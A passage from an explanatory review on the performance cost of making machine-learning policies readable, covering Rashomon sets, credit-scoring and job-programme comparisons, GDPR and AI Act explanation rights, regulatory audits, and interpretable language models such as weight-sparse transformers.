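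Bertsimas and colleagues also show that the number of steps is an incomplete measure of readability. In an invented example, they predict a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both measurements rescaled. Explaining this one term at a time takes two steps in either order and ends with the same model, which has an error of 0.25. But the error after the first step is 1.13 if height comes first and 4.74 if weight comes first. Starting with weight is worse than using neither term, which gives an error of 2.04, because the weight term alone predicts that heavier children are younger.

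They therefore score an explanation by multiplying the error of the intermediate model at each step k by γᵏ and adding up the results. A large γ favours explanations with few steps, while a small γ favours those that are accurate from the start. Changing γ changes the frontier and therefore the price.

The benchmark in the school example is the best weighted sum, not an opaque model, so 0.002 is only the performance lost by using a shorter weighted sum.

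### Why noisy data often have simple, accurate models

Many quite different models can often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four accounts of the same murder conflict. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best, such as one percentage point. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) states that interpretability requires giving up performance when this set contains no interpretable model.

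*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. The argument treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance r. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius r, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also be in the set. If the set contains five separate balls of this radius, it contains at least five simple models.

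The argument depends heavily on the assumption about closeness. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider this assumption reasonable for decision trees, since small trees can approximate larger ones, and they report that a tree about five levels deep often performs as well as a large collection of trees. One-sentence policies are much coarser, so the distance r is larger for them, and the Rashomon set must also be larger to guarantee that it contains such a policy.

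Noise helps by shrinking the differences between models. Suppose the outcomes follow a clear pattern, but chance reverses each one with probability ρ. A model that would have been wrong in a share e of cases is now wrong in a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

Noise of ρ = 0.3 raises a complex model's error rate from 5% to 32% and a simple model's from 7.5% to 33%. This cuts the approximation error, the gap between the two, by 60%, from 2.5 points to one, so a margin of one point now includes the simple model.

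Noise also raises the estimation error of complex models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads analysts to simpler ones:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error rate less certain. For a model with error rate e, the variance per case is e(1 − e). In the example above, this rises from about 0.05 to 0.22 for the complex model.
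2. Analysts are then more likely to choose a model that only looks good in the sample.
3. They notice the problem when they test the model on other data, and switch to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best, so some even simpler model may be among them.

They tested parts of this account by randomly reversing outcomes in real data sets. As they added noise to four data sets, the trees that performed best on held-out data became shallower. In a test on 12 data sets, the number of nearly optimal trees grew on average as they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes. They prove some of the steps under stated assumptions, but acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

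Noise doesn't make simple models accurate. It makes all models less accurate and narrows the lead of the complex ones.

### Images, language and very large data sets

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job. But nothing outside a photograph affects whether it shows a chair. Rudin considers computer vision and language processing noise-free in this sense, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both.

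When outcomes follow a complicated pattern without noise, the Rashomon set, meaning the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues mention an exception when cases are easy to tell apart. For example, almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in a standard test set, even though the correct answers contain little noise.

They also apply this reasoning to copying. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same case, so its answers contain no noise, even if the outcomes it learned from did. A simple model that imitates the network will therefore usually lose accuracy, while one fitted to the real outcomes may not. This is another reason to try learning a readable policy directly.

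Noise alone does not ensure that a simple model will perform nearly as well as a complex one. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem because several different words could come next in most sentences, yet large neural networks are far better at it than any short set of rules. No short set of rules can come close to the best model, and so much text is available that the network's estimation error is small.

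The same can happen with ordinary tables of data when there are enough rows. Suppose 400 combinations of customer characteristics each add a tenth of a cent per customer to the best policy's profit. No sentence could cover them all, so a readable policy might give up nearly 40 cents per customer. A network couldn't distinguish such small effects from noise with 10,000 customers, but it might learn most of them with hundreds of millions. The estimation error that pushes analysts towards simple models shrinks as data accumulate, even if the outcomes stay just as noisy.

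### Measured prices in credit and criminal justice

FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, supplied data on borrowers' credit histories for a 2018 competition to explain black-box models. The task was to predict who would default on a loan. The organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data, according to Rudin and colleagues, who compared several kinds of model on ten test samples.

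In the table, AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Model | Opaque | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | no | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | no | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | yes | 72.7% | 0.799 |
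| Eight-layer neural network | yes | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | yes | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Random forest | yes | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model scores groups of related facts, such as past delinquencies, and then combines the scores. It beat the best opaque model by 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.007 of AUC. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, less than one point below the best opaque model. Both accuracy differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of around two points in each figure.

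The results support the claim that readable models give up little accuracy on these data, but they don't show how much money a lender would lose by using one. The random forest scored three points below logistic regression, which suggests that some of the opaque models could have done better.

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This standard is looser than Zhang's one-sentence rule, which the additive model would fail. Requiring a policy that a bank clerk could recite may therefore reduce performance by more than any of these figures.

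Rudin and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that complex models predict recidivism (whether someone will commit another crime) no better than short scoring systems, but they give no figures for the gap. They also show 1,365 small decision trees that all perform nearly as well as the best on records that the news organisation ProPublica used to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score. This is direct evidence of a large Rashomon set, with many readable models to choose from. But because the set contains only small trees, it doesn't show how much better an opaque model could be.

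Rudin found a similar pattern in a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power company's engineers could discuss and help correct.

### Assigning jobseekers to training programmes

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) offers the most direct comparison with Zhang's experiment. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues studied people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003 and could receive one of five kinds of programme or none. They used past records to estimate how many of the next 31 months each person would spend in work under each option. Caseworkers had chosen the options rather than assigning them at random, so the estimates assume that the recorded characteristics include everything that affected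 both the choice of programme and later employment.

The opaque policy gives each person the option with the highest estimate. The readable policies are shallow decision trees that use age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. One version also uses gender and nationality.

| Policy | Months in work | Compared with a computer course for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque policy | 18.17 | +0.30 |
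| Tree, with gender and nationality | 17.91 | +0.04 |
| Tree, without gender and nationality | 17.88 | +0.01 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | |
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | −3.34 |

The better tree produces 0.27 fewer months of work per person over two and a half years than the opaque policy. This loss is about eight days, or 1.5% of the opaque policy's total. But the tree loses 88% of what the opaque policy gains by treating people differently, compared with 37% in the coupon experiment. The overall loss is small because one course suits almost everyone.

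The 0.27 months probably overstates how much performance is lost by making the policy readable. The opaque policy uses many more facts about each person than the tree does, so part of the gap comes from the tree having less information. A readable policy could use some of those facts too. Bearth and colleagues also appear to score the policies with the same kind of estimates that the opaque policy maximises. If an estimate for one programme is too high by chance, the opaque policy tends to choose that programme, and the error raises its score. No other policy could score higher on that measure.

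The caseworkers' much lower result has little to do with readability. They left about three quarters of people without a programme, partly because budgets and places were limited, while the other policies in the table assign everyone to one.

### Comparing models that nobody made readable

All of these comparisons test a restricted model against an unrestricted one on the same task. Other studies compare existing models to see whether the more interpretable ones perform worse. That approach can't measure how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

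*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied six neural networks that process images. The researchers extracted features from each network, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something in a picture, such as a traffic light. They showed participants examples of what activated a feature, then asked them to point to where it would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The four newer general-purpose models had less interpretable features than an older type of network of the same size.

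The researchers found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three kinds of visual task, and concluded that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant under the test that matches their reported figures. The strongest they found was −0.77, between how well participants' descriptions fitted the features and how well the models divided images into labelled regions. All six correlations for that task and for image classification were negative, as they would be if there were a trade-off.

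A significant correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either. Suppose one laboratory trains a model on ten times as many images as another and also makes its features easier to interpret. Its model may still perform better, even if making the features interpretable lowered its performance a lot. Measuring that loss would require training the same model on the same images with and without the restriction.

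The study also tests whether people can recognise individual features, which is a weaker standard than following a whole policy. Someone might recognise every feature in a network and still be unable to work out how the network combines them.

One of the six models, DINOv3, comes closer to the experiment needed. Its developers trained it to respond to specific parts of an image, and it was among the more interpretable of the general-purpose models and also one of the most capable. Colin and colleagues find this promising, but say direct experiments are needed to show whether such training reduces performance.

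## What readability is worth to regulators, overseers and the people affected

A readable policy earns less than the best opaque one, but the firm may get something in return. Zhang weighs three things: the profit from the campaign (Π), the penalty the firm can expect from regulators (R), and the long-term benefit of having a policy that customers and staff understand (B). The readable policy is the better choice when

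(R_opaque − R_readable) + (B_readable − B_opaque) > Π_opaque − Π_readable.

The right-hand side is the cost of explanation. Zhang puts a figure on the penalties but has no data on the long-term benefits.

### Comparing the lost profit with a fine

The penalty in Zhang's example comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The largest fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Zhang uses the €20 million, treats a euro as a dollar and assumes a 10% chance of enforcement, so the expected fine is $2 million. A firm with 10 million customers would lose 23 cents on each, or $2.3 million per campaign, by giving up its opaque policy. It would therefore be $300,000 better off keeping that policy. Zhang suggests regulators could remove this advantage with higher fines or more enforcement.

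The firm breaks even when the chance of a fine is 2.3/20, or 11.5%. Zhang gives no evidence for the 10% estimate, and a slightly higher one would have reversed the conclusion.

The 23-cent estimate is also too uncertain to show whether complying pays. At a 10% chance of a fine, complying pays if the cost of explanation is below 20 cents. The estimate is only 3 cents above that, and its standard error is roughly 17 cents. The rough 95% interval for the cost is −12 to +57 cents, so the break-even chance of a fine could be anywhere from below zero to 28.5%. If the true cost is negative, the firm would choose the one-sentence policy even if no law required it.

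Zhang assumes that the firm is small enough for the €20 million limit to apply, which is unlikely if it has 10 million customers. The retailer's customers averaged about 1.74 transactions in the year before the mailing. If each transaction was worth $150, about the median purchase that December, 10 million such customers would bring in $2.6 billion a year. The maximum fine would then be about $104 million, and a 2.2% chance of that fine would be enough to make complying worthwhile. But an authority might fine the firm far less than the maximum.

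The loss from complying and the fine may also cover different periods. The $2.3 million loss is for one month, and Zhang notes that a firm running such a campaign every month would lose $27.6 million a year. That is more than the full $20 million fine, so a firm that expected one such fine a year wouldn't comply even if the fine were certain. But the monthly figure comes from an electronics chain's Christmas season, and coupons probably matter less at other times of year. A data protection authority can also order a firm to stop using people's data in a certain way, and the firm would then lose the opaque policy as well as paying the fine.

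### Whether the GDPR requires a readable policy

The law probably doesn't penalise opaque coupon policies, because the GDPR's strictest rules on automated decisions don't cover an ordinary coupon. The discussion above assumes that the law does penalise them.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal effects on a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that operated until 2018, interpreted the article as a general ban with exceptions. A firm may make such decisions if a law authorises them, a contract with the person requires them, or the person has explicitly agreed.

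In 2017, the Working Party published draft guidelines on which decisions count as significant. According to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary, typical targeted advertising does not count, but it may if the profiling is intrusive or the advertiser targets vulnerable people. WilmerHale's *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling* adds that charging people different prices could count. A coupon is a kind of price difference, but missing a $10 discount would rarely stop someone from buying a camera.

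Other parts of the GDPR do apply to coupons. Customers can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the shop must then stop. The Working Party also expects firms to explain in simple terms how their profiling works, and to tell customers on request which segments they are in. Zhang's sentence would make both tasks easy, but a shop with an opaque policy can attempt them too.

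Lawyers have long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions, such as a refusal of credit. Zhang quotes a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but this phrase comes from Recital 71, in the law's preamble, which is not binding by itself. The safeguards in Article 22, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, are the rights to have a person step in, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

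The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, clarified that phrase in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

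The ruling thus requires an explanation of the decision but allows the policy behind it to stay opaque. Suppose a lender uses a neural network and refuses an applicant who has missed three payments. The lender can rerun the network with two missed payments, then with one, and tell her at what point it would have approved her. This answer is correct for her case because it comes from the network itself, unlike a reason from a second model that only imitates the network. The lender gives up no accuracy by providing it.

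Such an answer may not always be enough, since the lender must also describe how it used the applicant's data, which could be hard if the network combines hundreds of facts about each person. A readable policy would make it much easier to comply. The cost of explanation is therefore closer to an upper limit on the performance such a firm loses because of the GDPR than to an estimate of that loss.

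### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates an explicit right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

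The right in Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the list as covering fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list doesn't cover systems that issue a shop's coupons. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only for people whom the GDPR doesn't entitle to an explanation. One example would be an applicant whose case a human decided with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions.

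It is also unclear when the Article 86 right takes effect. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and a firm could argue that Article 86 covers no system until those rules take effect.

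Zhang notes that the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, and suggests that this might close the gap between the expected fine and the lost profit. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces the amended rules on penalties, shows that this maximum applies only to practices the Act bans outright. A lower maximum of €15 million or 3% applies to a list of other duties, which does not include Article 86, the right to an explanation. Each member state therefore sets its own penalty for refusing an explanation, except that the Commission's AI Office can fine firms it supervises directly up to the lower maximum for breaking any applicable provision. In Zhang's example, a 10% chance of a €15 million fine would mean an expected fine of €1.5 million, less than under the GDPR.

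### Simple models or targeted audits

A regulator may also want a readable policy so it can check that the firm isn't pursuing aims the regulator would object to. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether requiring simple models is a good way to do this. In their model, a lender builds a credit score that predicts as accurately as possible who will repay. The regulator has somewhat different aims, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups, and can take in only a few facts about how the score works.

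The regulator can choose among three approaches:

- impose no rule;
- allow only scores simple enough to understand in full, such as a weighted sum of five facts about each borrower;
- allow a complex score but audit it, by summarising it as a weighted sum of a few facts and requiring certain weights in that summary.

Under an audit, the regulator controls the part of the score that the summary captures, and the lender decides the rest. Let f(x) be the score the lender would like to give a borrower with characteristics x, and g(x) the score the regulator would like. As before, E is the average over everyone. The regulator's loss under each rule is

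audit: the smallest possible E[(f(x) − g(x) − a(x))²],

simple model: the smallest possible E[(g(x) − b(x))²],

where a(x) can be any weighted sum of the audited facts and b(x) any weighted sum of the facts the simple model may use, each plus a constant. An audit leaves whatever part of the disagreement the audited facts can't account for. A simple model leaves whatever part of the regulator's own ideal score is too complicated for it. Requiring simplicity is better for the regulator only when the second loss is smaller.

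An example with invented figures, based on one of theirs, shows how this works. Suppose that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points, and the lender and regulator agree about that. They disagree about borrowers who have a credit line secured on their home. The lender scores these borrowers 10 points higher than others, because they repay more often in normal times. A mildly cautious regulator would score them only 6 points higher. A regulator worried about a recession would score them 3 points lower, because such borrowers might then default more often. Half of all borrowers have a credit line like this, independently of past defaults, and the lender and both regulators want the same average score across all borrowers. To the cautious regulator, the lender's scores are therefore 2 points too high for borrowers with a credit line and 2 points too low for the rest.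 To the worried one, they are 6.5 points too high and 6.5 points too low. The table gives each regulator's loss in squared percentage points:

| Rule | Mildly cautious regulator | Regulator worried about a recession |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 42.25 |
| Simple model using only past defaults | 9 | 2.25 |
| Audit of past defaults | 4 | 42.25 |
| Audit of home credit lines | 0 | 0 |

The simple model ignores home credit lines. For the mildly cautious regulator, this is worse than letting the lender overrate them. The worried regulator does much better with the simple model, because the lender's treatment of credit lines is so far from what that regulator wants. Auditing the credit lines solves the whole problem, while auditing past defaults achieves nothing because nobody disagrees about them, even though they affect the score most.

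Blattner and colleagues call an audit targeted if it examines the facts that best account for the disagreement. Many existing explanation tools instead pick the facts that best summarise the model overall. They prove that a targeted audit is best for the regulator in their theoretical model.

They also consider two sides that agree on how likely an outcome is for each kind of person but care about different people. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model from a company that tested it on younger patients. A fully flexible model fitted to enough data would be right for patients of every kind, so the hospital would need no rule. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the company would choose a compromise that suits its own sample.

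### What the rules did to credit scores

Blattner and colleagues then tested the rules on about 300,000 American credit records with 518 facts about each borrower. The lender's complex score was a large collection of decision trees. The simple score was a weighted sum of five facts, and the audits also used five facts. The regulator wanted smaller differences between the scores of minority and other applicants. In the table, the approval gap is how much more often the lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants if it approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The error is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes.

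| Rule | Approval gap (percentage points) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple score, weights chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple score, weights chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| General audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit removed the gap and raised the error by 10%. Simple scores raised it by 18% or 22% and left part of the gap in place. (The paper's introduction states that the simple model reduces the gap *by* 1.0 points, but according to its table 1.0 is what remains.)

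The general audit included the percentage of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. The regulator lowered the weight of this percentage in the summary from 0.256 to 0.143. For a borrower with 10 percentage points more overdue accounts than another, this cut the predicted risk of default by about 1.1 points.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the score would work in a recession. The researchers simulated this by assuming that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. With no rule, the lender's error in a recession was 0.178. Requiring a simple score but letting the lender choose the weights raised the error to 0.196, so the regulator would have done better to impose no rule. Even when the regulator chose the weights, the simple score only lowered the error to 0.175. The targeted audit lowered it to 0.156.

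Blattner and colleagues conclude that regulators and lenders both do better with audits than with simple models. In the recession test, whether both gain depends on who chooses the simple score's weights. The lender gives recessions a weight of 20%. With that weighting, its average error is 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.142 with a simple score that uses the regulator's weights and 0.123 with one that uses its own. The lender would therefore prefer a simple score to this audit if it could choose the weights.

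The comparison probably understates how well readable models can perform, because the one it uses, a weighted sum of five facts, is weak. On the credit data from the FICO competition, better readable models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones. If a readable score could match the collection of trees, the regulator could require it with little loss of performance and would see the whole model.

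The audits are also hard for a regulator to design. To set the weights, the researchers first fitted the regulator's own ideal score to the same data, using the same complex method as the lender. A regulator without the data or staff to do this would have to guess the weights. The lender in the model also isn't trying to hide anything. It only wants accurate predictions, so whatever the audit doesn't examine is harmless except where the two sides are known to disagree. A targeted audit doesn't protect against problems nobody has thought of, but someone who reads a short policy in full might notice one.

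### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

People need more than access to a model to notice its faults. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Some versions of the model used more facts about each flat than others, but all made the same predictions.

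People who saw the workings of a model that used only a few facts were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw any model's workings were also worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. The researchers think the extra information probably overloaded them. Someone reading the model's weights has less attention left for the flat being assessed.

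This is a problem for the simplest argument for readability, that a person who can follow a model will catch its errors. Blattner and colleagues also model a regulator with limited attention, but they assume that the regulator can fully understand a simple score without further effort. The experiments suggest that reading even a short formula takes attention that the reader might need elsewhere.

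However, the participants were judging single predictions, which is a different task from checking a whole policy. In the sentence that Zhang copied from the neural network, for example, the "Expo" clause probably covers nearly all of the retailer's customers. A reader who knows how rarely those customers buy anything can tell that something is wrong with the clause, without data on individual customers and without a time limit. A similar fault in the network would be visible only in its decisions.

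Rudin's argument that readable models help analysts find faults in their data also concerns this second task. The experiments with flats don't test it, since participants couldn't correct the model and refit it. To test it fairly, researchers could plant faults in several policies, give analysts either the readable or the opaque version, and count how many faults each group found in the same time. They could also put a value on part of B by estimating how much profit each undetected fault would have lost.

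The value of readability also depends on what an overseer can do about a fault. In the experiments, participants who distrusted a prediction could enter a different price. A clerk at the till can't change the coupon policy. If the policy is readable, the clerk can report that a clause makes no sense, but a clerk who has only the network's decision can report little more than that a customer was unhappy.

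### When customers know the rule

Customers who can read a policy can also change their behaviour to benefit from it, a possibility that Zhang's calculation leaves out.

The winning sentence lists several ways to qualify for a coupon. One is to have spent a small amount in last year's holiday promotion, so a customer could buy a $5 cable this year to get $10 off next year. The shop would earn $2.25 on the cable at Zhang's 45% margin. If the customer would have bought a camera next year anyway, the shop would then lose $10.37 on the coupon and postage.

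If 2% of all customers did something like this, the loss would average about 21 cents per customer, nearly as much as the cost of explanation. But only 3.6% of the retailer's customers bought anything that December. To reach 2%, more than half of these buyers would have to game the rule a year ahead, which is unlikely for $10. People have much stronger reasons to game a rule that decides who gets a loan.

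*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes a large field experiment in Kenya on how people change their behaviour in response to decision rules. A smartphone app paid participants according to how they used their phones, the kind of data that some lenders use to judge borrowers. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change each kind of behaviour, and used these estimates to design rules that would still work once people responded to them. These rules performed better than rules fitted by standard methods, which assume that behaviour stays the same.

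A shop could apply the same idea by dropping clauses from its sentence that customers can easily satisfy. This would lower its profit when nobody games the rule, and so raise the measured cost of explanation, but it might raise the profit the shop makes after publishing the rule. The best sentence for a shop that keeps its policy private may therefore not be the best one to publish.

Some gaming helps the firm. Under another part of the winning sentence, customers get coupons if they bought at least two items at Christmas over the past two years and spent less than $200 in spring. A customer who buys a second Christmas present to qualify brings in extra sales, but the spring condition gives customers a reason to spend less. If someone who has spent $180 buys a $50 radio elsewhere to stay under the limit, the shop loses $22.50 of profit and then gives her $10 off.

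*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023), by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, uses a mathematical model of a firm and the people it assesses. In this model, the firm gains by revealing its algorithm under a broad range of conditions, because it can use the published rule to encourage people to improve in ways it values. For example, an employer that openly rewards a relevant qualification may get better-qualified applicants. In some cases, the algorithm also predicts better after the firm reveals it. The people assessed are not always better off, since they may have to put in the effort to improve.

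Zhang expects similar benefits for shops. Customers who understand the rule can learn how to get the next coupon, which may make them more loyal, and staff find the rule easier to defend. These benefits belong in B, along with any losses from customers gaming the rule. A shop could measure their combined effect by applying the same policy to all its customers, telling a random half about it, and comparing what the two groups spend over the following year.

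### Effects on consumers

In Zhang's application, customers as a group would lose very little if the shop switched to the sentence, because it would mail only 2.5% fewer coupons. Those who no longer get one could at least find out why, though a loyal customer might not like hearing that she gets no discount because she spent too much in spring.

A legal requirement would also affect competing firms, and could change the prices and services they offer. Behnam Mohammadi and colleagues model this in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2024), with two competing firms, consumers with differing preferences and a policymaker who wants to maximise the welfare of everyone involved. They find that requiring full explanations can be unnecessary, and can leave both firms and consumers worse off than letting firms decide how much to explain.

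This result shows only that harm is possible, because it depends on how the model represents competition and what consumers want. It also concerns explanations of AI decisions in general, whereas a readable policy would change the decisions themselves. Zhang's experiment can't test the result because it covers one retailer for one month and holds prices and competitors' behaviour fixed.

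## The price of building readability into language models

Zhang could state the price of readability in cents because a coupon policy earns a profit. A language model has no single profit figure, so researchers who build readable ones usually report a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation the readable model needs to perform as well as an ordinary one.

The change of unit is possible because developers can often recover the performance a language model loses to a constraint by making the model larger or training it on more text. But a one-sentence coupon policy stays coarse however long a computer searches for it.

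### Reading a multiplier off two loss curves

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text it was not trained on. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%.

Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training computation grows. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found that the loss of ordinary models was roughly proportional to C^(−0.060), where C is the computation used. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary model follows this curve and a readable one always has a loss 10% higher:

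| Units of computation | Ordinary model's loss | Readable model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 4.9 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 2.87 |

Comparing the two losses in one row gives the gap at equal computation, which is 0.30 in the first. For the multiplier, look for the same loss in both columns. The ordinary model reaches 3.00 with one unit and the readable model with 4.9, so the multiplier is 4.9. If the readable curve is r times as high and b is the exponent (0.060 here), then

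multiplier = r^(1/b).

Making up for a 1% increase in loss takes 18% more computation. The same absolute increase can take very different amounts of computation to offset, depending on the starting loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. On the curve above, offsetting the first rise would take about 120 times the computation, and offsetting the second about 6 times.

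When the two curves aren't parallel, the multiplier depends on the loss at which the analyst reads it. If the readable model's loss levels off above that value, no amount of computation is enough to reach it. Both models also have to be well trained, just as both coupon policies had to be the best of their kind, because a poorly trained ordinary model makes readability seem to need less extra computation than it does.

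### Removing 999 connections in every thousand

Almost all language models are transformers, networks whose neurons pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends on many others and is hard to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

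They then wrote 20 small coding tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they used a search procedure to look for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. When they disabled only the circuit, the model failed at the task.

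One circuit decides how to close a quotation. Python accepts single or double quotes, but the closing one must match the opening one. Suppose the text so far is `print('hello`. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer react to the opening quote. One is active for either kind of quote and so marks where the quotation starts. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
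2. A later component called an attention head, which brings information forward from earlier in the text, looks for the place the first neuron marked. It copies the second neuron's value from there, which is negative in this case.
3. The negative value makes a single closing quote more likely. A positive one would have favoured a double quote.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could draw all of it.

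A second circuit shows how such a drawing can help predict a model's errors. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. Anyone who understands the circuit can therefore predict that the model will treat a long nested list as flat. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

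### What the sparse models cost

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and to run than ordinary models of comparable ability. They give this range in their list of limitations and explain much of the inefficiency in an appendix on hardware. They don't derive the range in either place, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

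Much of the extra computing time comes from how the chips work. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and a block that is nearly all zeros takes as long as a full one. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for such blocks, and about 60 trillion in its more flexible units, which could skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues found the flexible units faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. They developed some faster routines but didn't use them for training, where other steps still work with full blocks.

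A chip that skipped every zero weight with no overhead could run the sparsest models with about a thousandth of the multiplications, which might offset most of the extra compute they need. Gao and colleagues argue that no chip can do this, because it would need room for wiring that can take any weight to any place. They expect better training methods and software to reduce the extra compute, but still consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

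The multiplier also depends on how sparse the model is. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss, but the extra zeros also require computation on today's chips.

### A narrow passage in every layer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) restrict a model's activations rather than its weights. At each point in a text, the state of their larger model is a list of 2,048 numbers. Ordinary models seem to store many more features than that by overlapping them, so a single number rarely means anything on its own.

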